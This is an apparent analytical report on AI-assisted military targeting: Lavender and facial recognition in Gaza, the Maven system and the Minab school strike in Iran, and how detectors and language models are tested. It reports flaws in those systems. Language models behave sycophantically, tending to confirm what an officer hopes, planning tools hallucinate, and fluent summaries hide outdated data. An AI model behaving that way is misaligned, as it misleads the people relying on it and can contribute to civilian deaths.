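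Another tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks phones to alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Phone tracking can give the wrong location for someone who has left their phone behind. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports one soldier's recollection of a strike on an apartment whose owner had gone out without his phone. A camera might have shown that he had left. His two young daughters were at home, and the soldier said both died.

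### Faces at checkpoints and in homes

Facial recognition is used to identify a particular person, rather than a type of object as a vehicle detector does. The software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a list of numbers, and compares them with the numbers for stored photographs. If the closest photograph is similar enough, the software reports a match. Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that a match can identify a person but cannot establish whether the law protects them from attack.

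On 23 November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that displaced Palestinians had to show identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a facial recognition scan. The New York Times later reported that Unit 8200 ran a facial recognition programme at checkpoints, using Google Photos and software from the Israeli company Corsight. The programme could also pick out faces in crowds and grainy drone footage. Recognising faces in drone footage is especially difficult. With the hypothetical attack-drone camera described earlier, a face 15 centimetres wide at 500 metres would cover less than a fifth of a pixel, so the drone would need a far longer lens. From above, the camera might also capture mostly hair rather than the face.

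Soldiers told the Times that Corsight's software made mistakes, particularly when footage was grainy or faces were partly hidden, according to the AI Incident Database. In mid-November 2023, the software flagged the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha as wanted while he was trying to leave Gaza with his family. Israeli forces held him for two days, during which they beat and interrogated him. Soldiers later called his detention a "mistake", Firstpost reported.

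Two kinds of mistake could explain this. The software may have matched Abu Toha's face to somebody else's photograph, in which case sharper images or a stricter threshold might have prevented the error. Or it may have correctly matched him to a photograph of himself that should not have been on the list. An officer said that Google Photos could identify people whose features were barely visible, according to MediaNama (2024). That ability would help prevent false matches, but it would also make the software more likely to pick out people who were wrongly listed.

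The documented harms at checkpoints are detention, interrogation and beating. One official said the purpose was to create a "hit list" of people connected to Hamas. This suggests that the purpose went beyond arrests, but it does not show that any checkpoint match led to a strike.

There is better evidence that facial recognition contributed to strikes on homes. A soldier told the Post that the military obtained live photographs of people in their homes, by a method the soldier would not describe, and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database to trace people Lavender had flagged. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members. Some of the people photographed may have been relatives, and the soldier said commanders accepted that they would die too. This account comes from one anonymous soldier,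 but it is specific about how the system worked.

### Long watch lists

Even a very accurate system produces many false matches against a long watch list, because it compares each face with every photograph on the list. If *f* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of people on the list, the chance that somebody who is not on it matches at least one person is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

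Suppose that *f* is one in a million and that the list has 37,000 people, the number Lavender reportedly marked. Both figures are illustrations, since the checkpoint list may be much shorter or longer. Each person who isn't on the list then has about a 3.6% chance of being falsely matched. If 10,000 people pass through in a day and 100 of them are on the list, the software might correctly flag 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 360 of the other 9,900, so only one flag in five would be right. If the list had only 100 people, the software would make about one false match a day.

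The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true because brothers and cousins often look alike. Poor light and movement can also raise *f*. At a checkpoint, a soldier can catch many false matches by comparing the name on an identity card with the name the software gives, but this check is not possible for a face in drone footage.

### Twenty seconds and a sample of several hundred

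The journalist Yuval Abraham made Lavender public in April 2024. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the first weeks, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

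This check would catch very few mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 people marked as militants are not militants, and that one of those 10 is a woman. Removing her leaves 9 errors among 99 people, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the lists could be a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if enough analysts investigated each name. The military may have had enough analysts, as the Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If half of them had checked names for eight hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 people and finished in about 15 days. They had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations, but the 20-second check still seems to have had more to do with the demand for targets than with a lack of staff.

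Permission to rely on Lavender came after intelligence staff manually checked several hundred randomly chosen targets about two weeks into the war, according to a passage of Abraham's article reposted by iSideWith. The reported error rate was about 10%. A sample of that size is large enough for a rough estimate. If 30 of 300 people were wrongly identified, the true rate for the list would probably be between 7% and 14%.

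But the result depends on what the checkers counted as an error. Andersin cites testimony that the military widened its definition of a Hamas operative and that it came to include civil defence and police workers. A checker using that definition would count it as correct when the system marked a policeman. The result also applies only to the threshold in use at the time, and a lower one would probably have let in more mistakes.

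Ten percent of 37,000 gives an estimate of 3,700 people whom Lavender marked wrongly. The military did not necessarily attack all of them. The estimate also leaves out the families and neighbours of people whom Lavender marked correctly.

In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, an interviewee gives an error rate of 15% and says Lavender linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for poor sourcing and for subtitles that make some testimony sound more definite than it was, so the new figures should be treated with caution. The claim about cursory checks has wider support, because the Post also heard that at times the only check was whether the target was male, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without checking Lavender's predictions.

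The IDF rejects this account. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, it said that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. This is difficult to reconcile with the Unit 8200 talk. In a longer explanation, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must never rely on Lavender alone to identify a target. That may well be the rule, but the officers were describing what people did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF could strengthen its case by publishing how often its analysts rejected people whom Lavender had marked.

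### The review that officers and lawyers were meant to give

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it before it entered the target bank, according to the Post. An Israeli military source described the full process in *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, published by the news agency JNS. Analysts compile the intelligence, and an intelligence officer verifies it. Other staff plan the strike, and legal advisers review the intelligence and the plan. A commander then approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back, and may reconsider if new information arrives.

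The military argues that the witnesses in *NAZA* usually saw only the early stages. The filmmakers reply that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations. Even if the military is right, the later stages are not well suited to catching a mistaken identity, because lawyers and commanders work largely from the intelligence file. The Post reported that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources.

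At the start of the war, the military also cut the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A made-up example shows the possible effect. Lavender marks 100 people as militants, 10 of them wrongly. Each source independently confirms 90% of the real militants and, by mistake, 20% of the others. With no source required, 10% of the people on the list are wrongly marked. Requiring one source leaves 81 militants and 2 people wrongly marked, or 2.4%. Requiring two leaves about 73 militants and an average of 0.4 people wrongly marked, or 0.5%.

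Authority to approve strikes moved down the ranks. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* reports that an order at 1pm on 7 October let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters even if the attacks risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledges using such thresholds but says they determine how senior the approving officer must be. According to Fabian, in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, it also says it never automatically authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths. Still, a higher threshold for mid-ranking officers means fewer strikes need a senior officer's approval.

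IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, lists the lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns about Israel's use of these tools. The IDF says it does assess the results of its strikes and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. In its explanation of the Gospel and Lavender, updated in October 2026, it does not mention any review of how the two tools performed. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had contributed to unlawful deaths, after the military had left the group's detailed questions unanswered for four months. South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague also raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions.

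Netanyahu has demanded the prosecution of the soldiers who spoke in *NAZA*. If that deters others from speaking, it will be harder to learn how the reviews worked in practice, because most of what is publicly known about them comes from soldiers who talked without permission.

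## The 2026 war with Iran and the Minab school strike

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign named Operation Epic Fury, and hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It was the first large American campaign to use machine vision and a language model in one platform, the Maven Smart System. A strike that day hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

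The evidence so far suggests that the school strike happened mainly because nobody corrected an old entry in a target database, though many people immediately blamed AI. Officials also say that some staff trusted software to catch such errors.

### One target every 86 seconds

The first-day figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. After the first day, US forces therefore hit roughly 400 targets a day until 11 March and a little under 300 a day after that.

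A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a team spent 30 minutes checking each one, the work would take 500 hours and occupy about 21 teams round the clock. At 300 a day, about six teams would be enough. A military that had been preparing for a war could have provided either number of teams.

Staff could also have checked the first-day targets before the first day. Many came from lists that analysts had built over years, and 10 or 11 teams could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 of them in the two days before the attack. But the officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. Staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, which would have done no harm if staff had spent the saved hours checking targets.

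Half an hour may also be less time than it sounds, because one target can be a whole compound. The strikes at Minab hit at least five buildings, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). A team with 30 minutes for the compound would have had about six minutes for each building.

### What officials have confirmed about AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that American forces were "leveraging a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. "AI tools" could mean anything from a vision model to a document search. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave more detail at a Palantir conference the next day. According to Klare's account of the speech, Maven used satellite and drone imagery in Iran as well as its other sources, and proposed weapons and routes of attack.

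Officials have confirmed on the record that the military used Maven in Iran and that Maven used imagery. They have not said how many of the 13,000 targets were first detected in an image. The White House count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. As in the 2024 strikes on Iraq and Syria, machine vision would probably have helped more with launchers and radars than with headquarters and factories.

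Most of what is known about the language model comes from people who asked not to be named. Five of them said that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven, and that Anthropic's Claude partly powered the American version. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over how it could use the model.) Accounts of what Claude did differ a good deal:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it scanning and summarising documents.
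- The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
- Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists, rank them by importance and produce new lists from damage reports.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is suspiciously close to the number of targets the military hit. If the software sorted or summarised an existing list, somebody could easily have described the whole list as its suggestions.

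No published figure gives Maven's accuracy in Iran. The figures Air Force Times mentions alongside the Minab strike are the ones Bloomberg reported in 2024, before the war.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base belonging to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

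The school was one of more than 30 named Shajareh Tayyebeh, or "good tree", which served families close to the Guard and other state bodies. Its pupils included children of officers on the base next door and local children from Minab, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and entered a remark in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and none updated the database either.

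That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. At least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to it. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described "long-standing deficiencies" in MIDB. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. MARS is now in use alongside MIDB, but MIDB still holds the authoritative data.

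MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which record the schools, hospitals and mosques that forces must avoid. A remark that stays in another tool therefore neither adds a school to the no-strike list nor removes it from the target list. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped after Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut the office.

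Updating such records is slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old targets and needed more than a year to finish the critical ones. Before the attack on Iran, they updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. That order made sense if missile launchers were the main danger to American forces, but the lack of verification was a good reason to leave those fixed sites off the first day's list.

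CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform issued warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets needed rechecking, but senior commanders set the warnings aside. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

Target vetting and a civilian harm review might also have helped. In vetting, officials would look at new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is, but joint doctrine makes this stage optional. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started this formal process. The command's civilian harm team, which Hegseth's cuts had reduced from ten people to one, did not review the site. Its review had become routine but was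 not mandatory.

The same kind of error happened before any of this software existed. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, using old maps, mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### The strike and the count of the dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

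Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a third strike that probably landed close by, and the Associated Press could not verify the number. The type of missile is less uncertain, because weapons experts found that fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile.

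Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. Airwars spent months identifying victims from open sources and has names for 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults include 26 school staff and five parents. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count from April.

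| Count | Total deaths | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified | Associated Press |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of the dead | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Bloomberg's estimate, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 | Los Angeles Times |

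The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on names, and the prosecutor's count is very close to it. The figure of 168 children is probably a mistake. The Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the toll for adults and children together, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

Airwars estimates that between 95 and 111 people were injured. Its count covers only Minab, so it cannot be used with the figure of 13,000 targets to calculate a rate of civilian deaths for the war. Airwars also found that the strikes on Iran hit more sites in their opening days than other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza.

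### What investigators have found

By 11 March a preliminary American inquiry had found that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose coding still labelled the school as a military target. Cooper appointed a general from outside the command to run a full investigation. The general submitted a report in April, which Central Command is still reviewing.

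In September, officials involved in the investigation described its findings to Bloomberg as a series of preventable failures. They listed old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts in civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI. This is the fullest account so far, but the officials were unnamed and the Pentagon has not released the document they described.

President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had carried out the attack. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report on the strike would not be published until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. As of 22 November, officials had still not explained the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий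 завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic.

As of early July, the military had also not ordered the last of three standard damage reviews, which might have helped. After a notable strike, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally use this review to go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The first two reviews took place within a week and pointed to the United States. A US official told CNN that the outside investigation was meant to replace the third review, while another source said both could have gone ahead together.

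It isn't clear what the Americans thought the building was. According to Newser, people familiar with the operation said that the target list identified it as a factory and that someone may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Bloomberg's sources called it a naval facility. Cooper said in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The difference matters for any check of the images, because a reviewer who expects a factory will not be surprised by a large building with a paved yard and no ships.

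In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it properly, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is a different failure from relying on an outdated database entry, though the intelligence could have moved the whole compound up the target list. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It concluded that the United States had acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime.

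### Whether machine vision played a part

No published finding shows that a vision model marked the school or that any software selected it as a target. People familiar with American targeting told Albergotti that a compound like this would be a deliberate target, meaning one that people select in advance, and that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. In March, officials told the Times that the inquiry had examined AI models and other programs, and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

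This is compatible with the later finding of too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff appear to have relied on Maven for a check it was not making. They expected it to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target, though the officials could not say where that expectation came from. Palantir says that identifying such deficiencies is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

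The warnings that CNN's sources describe point to different failures depending on whether the target-development platform and Maven are the same system. If they are separate, a commander may have dismissed a warning in one while staff took the lack of a warning in the other as reassurance. If they are the same, staff were right to expect warnings, and the failure was in ignoring them. The Pentagon should be able to settle this in its report.

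Software may have helped to select the school in a weaker sense, by raising the priority of a building that people had already listed. The officials told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. If Maven did the ranking, this would be a failure of the platform, or perhaps of the language model, rather than of machine vision, because ranking database entries doesn't require an image.

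Klare goes further, saying that according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an "AI-generated target list". The Times' account of the assessment does not mention such a list, and Klare also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. The claim that AI chose the school is unproven.

Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make the Minab error, because software can take in far more information than people can. That gives AI too much credit. Maven did take in the information about Minab, including the wrong label, and passed it on. Software with access to more sources will catch a bad entry only if somebody has built it to compare those sources.

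### Whether a recent image would have caught the error

Software for comparing satellite images lines up two pictures of the same place, allows for differences in light, season and camera angle, and marks the areas that still differ. According to Albergotti's sources, people review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and commonly send a site for this comparison if something looks odd. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. A weakness of this arrangement is that the software runs only after a person becomes suspicious.

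When a program compares two pictures to find changes, the age of the older one matters as much as the age of the newer one. The Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019. By then the dividing walls had been complete since at least 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. A program comparing a picture from 2019 with one from 2026 might therefore have found very little change. To detect the building's separation from the base, it would have needed a picture from before 2013, when the building was still part of the base.

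This also weakens "outdated imagery" as an explanation, because a picture from 2019 would already have shown a school. The label was out of date, and nobody with the power to change it compared it with the picture. The analyst who did notice the mismatch was working in 2019.

An ordinary military detector would not have solved the problem either. A model trained to find trucks and launchers does not mark schools, so the analyst would see no detections, just as with an empty warehouse. To help, the software would need to recognise signs of civilian use, such as play markings, or report that a supposed naval facility had shown no military activity for years. Sports fields alone would be poor evidence, since military bases have them too.

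Such a check could be practical even if it raised many false alarms. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian sites, and the software flags 9 of them along with 20% of the other 990. Reviewers would then have 207 sites to examine. At 30 minutes each, that would take about 104 hours, or just over four teams for one day, compared with 21 teams to check everything. The check could therefore save time even with a far higher false alarm rate than in most uses of machine vision. That rate could be acceptable because a false alarm takes half an hour to review, while a miss may lead to a strike that kills a hundred people.

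The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An automated comparison of the target list with public maps could have flagged it for a person to examine. That would have required no image analysis and might have taken even less effort.

A competent check of recent images would very probably have identified the school. It is much less certain that this would have stopped the strike, because one person had already noticed and recorded the change, and commanders had already set aside warnings about old data. Another warning would have helped only if it had reached someone who could take the target off the list, and if the default had been to hold fire until that person responded.

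Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that the target lists contained other bad entries.

### The September hearing and the military's response

On 16 September 2026 the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told it that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendations.

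The Minab strike supports the point about information better than the point about time. An officer who saw only the label "naval facility" and a set of coordinates could have studied them for an hour without learning that the building was a school. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check another source.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to worry less about how autonomous a system is and to ask instead whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These are better questions for a case like Minab, where no weapon chose its own target and the hard part has been finding out who or what put the school on the first day's target list. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that faster targeting makes it difficult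 to tell afterwards whether a person exercised real judgement before a strike.

Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned in March of people becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". In June he said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. But he also blamed a shortage of people, saying that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find anyone to do the work. If he is right, an order to check every target more carefully would not be enough, because there may be too few people who know how.

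The Defense Intelligence Agency responded to questions about the databases by saying that its analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with the combatant commands. It did not directly address the mislabelled school or the delays to MARS. Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, and its spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, described such meetings as part of the command's culture. Neither response explains why a correct observation from 2019 had still not reached the target list in 2026. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, had asked Hegseth this in July and requested an answer by 14 August.

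## How machine vision differs from language models in risk and testing

The platform that American forces used in Iran contained both detectors and a language model, and people arguing over Minab often treated the two as one thing called "AI". Detectors and language models make different mistakes, and testers can measure a detector's mistakes fairly directly, which is much harder with a language model.

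| | Machine vision | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find, label or follow objects in images | Search, summarise, rank or draft on request |
| Training data | Images that people labelled for the purpose | Web text, books, code and much else |
| Output | A marked area, a label and a confidence score | Free text, or a list with reasons |
| Typical error | Misses a truck, or marks a rock as one | Leaves out a date or a doubt, or states a guess as fact |
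| What a reviewer can check | The mark against the image | Each statement against its source, and the sources for anything left out |

### Checking a box and checking a paragraph

A reviewer can compare a machine vision detection with the image in seconds, although a good decoy looks like a launcher to the reviewer too. A language model's summary of 40 intelligence reports is harder to check because the evidence is spread across all of them. The reviewer can check a cited sentence by opening the report it cites, but has to read all 40 reports to find out what the summary left out.

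With both machine vision and language models, omissions are harder to catch than false outputs. A person can check a truck that the software has marked in seconds, but finding one it missed means searching the whole image. In the Army's 2021 test, people working alone needed more than five hours for that search.

Rankings are even harder to check. An officer who reviews the top 50 of 1,000 targets cannot tell whether the target ranked 400th should have been ranked 20th. The model can generate reasons for its ranking, but the officer would have to check those too.

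*Measuring the Machines that Kill*, an essay by benvanroo, argues that fluent writing adds a risk because it can hide missing or outdated data. On a dashboard, an empty field or a date of 2013 is obvious, but a language model can turn the same data into a confident paragraph about a naval facility that mentions neither. Benvanroo worked around Maven from 2018 to 2020 and co-founded Legion Intelligence, a defence AI company that sells software for controlling such models. He therefore has a commercial interest, but the danger is real. The old entry for Minab also got past people who were using ordinary databases, so a visible date helps only if somebody looks at it.

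GZERO Media lists sycophancy, escalation, bias and hallucination among the faults that the US military knows about and cannot yet fix well enough. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user. For example, if an officer asks a language model to confirm that a building is a headquarters, it may tend to agree. Machine vision has no real counterpart to this fault, because the score a detector gives a truck does not depend on what the officer hopes to find.

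### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

The claimed benefit of adding language models to Maven is mostly speed. The best-known figure, a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in Manson's book, but publications differ on what it means. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarising an extract in WIRED, described it as targets hit, GZERO Media as targets the system could process, and CSIS as a fivefold increase in targeting speed.

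The version that says "process" is the most believable, because American forces hit a little over 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran and far fewer on an average day afterwards. Each strike also requires an aircraft or missile, which a language model does not provide.

Even as a processing rate, the figure implies a lot about how staff spent their time. If the same number of people handle five times as many targets, the staff time for each target falls to a fifth. Let *s* be the share of that time which went on tasks the language model speeds up. Even if the model cut those tasks to nothing, the gain could not exceed:

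speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

A fivefold gain therefore requires *s* to be at least 80%. That is possible, since gathering and reading material took up most of an analyst's day, but people's checks also have to fit into the remaining fifth unless the language model shortens them too. At 5,000 targets a day, a new one arrives every 17 seconds. Giving each a half-hour check would occupy about 104 teams round the clock, compared with 21 at 1,000 a day.

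### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The 2025 rounds covered the steps after somebody has identified a target or a problem, and did not test detection.

In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that match a weapon to a target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force described the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor, which detects heat, for a target under cloud.

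The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favorable account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. It also reports that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of those 300 would be unusable, and at 90%, about 30 would be. No commander would read 300 options, so the useful figure would be the validity of the top three or four, which neither account gives.

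DASH-3, in September 2025, set broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. The best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, while people took about 19 minutes and managed 48%, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force news release. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, later added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

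- The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet beforehand.
- None of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

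The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, and the Air Force did not publish figures for the others. The best result in any group is partly due to luck with the particular problems set.

Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3, but the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced its effects manually, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. The infrared mistake from DASH-2 was therefore much less likely to recur.

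It isn't clear how many of the tools were language models. The Air Force calls them "microservices", meaning small programs that each do one job. Ohlund's warning about language models that don't know military jargon suggests some were. An ordinary optimisation program with no rule about cloud would make the infrared mistake just as easily. The trials are therefore better evidence about planning software in general than about language models.

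### How testers examine a vision model

When Project Maven began, its team had no experience testing AI and the Pentagon had no manual for it, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The team borrowed methods from companies and universities.

Testing starts with labelled images that the supplier has never seen. Every supplier provided its own results, but Maven insisted on running further tests on withheld data. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, memorisation inflates the model's score. Testers avoid this by holding back whole flights from the training set.

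They then run the model and compare its boxes with the human ones. Besides precision and recall, Maven used the F-score, which combines the two. In its commonest form:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F-score of about 0.64. A model with 64% precision and 64% recall has the same score, but it finds more launchers and raises many more false alarms. The F-score is useful for comparing versions of one model, but an officer deciding whether to rely on a model needs both its precision and its recall.

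Averaging results across different conditions hides even more. Suppose a test includes 1,000 launchers, 900 photographed in clear weather and 100 in snow. If recall is 90% in clear weather and 30% in snow, overall recall is 84%, and a unit heading for a snowy front couldn't tell from that figure that the system misses 70% of launchers in snow. Testers therefore report precision and recall separately for each condition.

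Testing each combination of conditions separately takes many images. Four seasons, three sensors, three viewing angles and four kinds of terrain make 144 combinations. With 30 launchers in each, the testers need 4,320 labelled launchers. Even then, if the system finds 20 of the 30 launchers in one combination, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. The missile recogniser's accuracy fell to 25% when a new sensor created a combination its developers had not covered.

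Testers can fill some of the gaps with little effort by altering images. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) worked through an example with a detector for drone video. They compared how well it detected people in the original video and in two blurred versions, and how well it detected vehicles in video from two drones, one with a poor camera and one with a better one. They also plotted where in the picture the detector failed, and found that most of the wrong or missing detections were near the edges. An average score would not show this pattern, but an operator who knew about it could keep the road in the middle of the picture.

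Alterations cover only the changes that somebody thought of making. Blurring a summer photograph does not put snow on the roof of a truck.

Before trying a model on live flights, the Maven team checked in a laboratory that it worked with the rest of the equipment. There were no formal performance requirements, so a model went into service mainly when the team and the users agreed that it was good enough. This was partly reasonable, because the users knew what they needed, but none of them had used AI before, and the team had to explain the test scores to them. Seif and colleagues also warn that controlled trials may not capture the complications of real operations.

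The last stage, monitoring after release, includes testing each update. In 2019 or 2020, a new version of a Maven vision model scored worse than the version already in service, and testing on more data gave the same result. Users needed the update immediately, but the team held it back. They then discovered that the supplier had lost several important data scientists, whose replacements had not tested the new version properly. Because the Pentagon had its own withheld test images, it did not have to rely on the supplier's assessment of the update.

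Monitoring accuracy in daily use is more difficult because new images have no labels. Analysts' decisions to accept or reject each detection give a rough measure of precision, unless the analysts accept everything. To measure recall, someone has to search a random sample of images from scratch, including images in which the software marked nothing.

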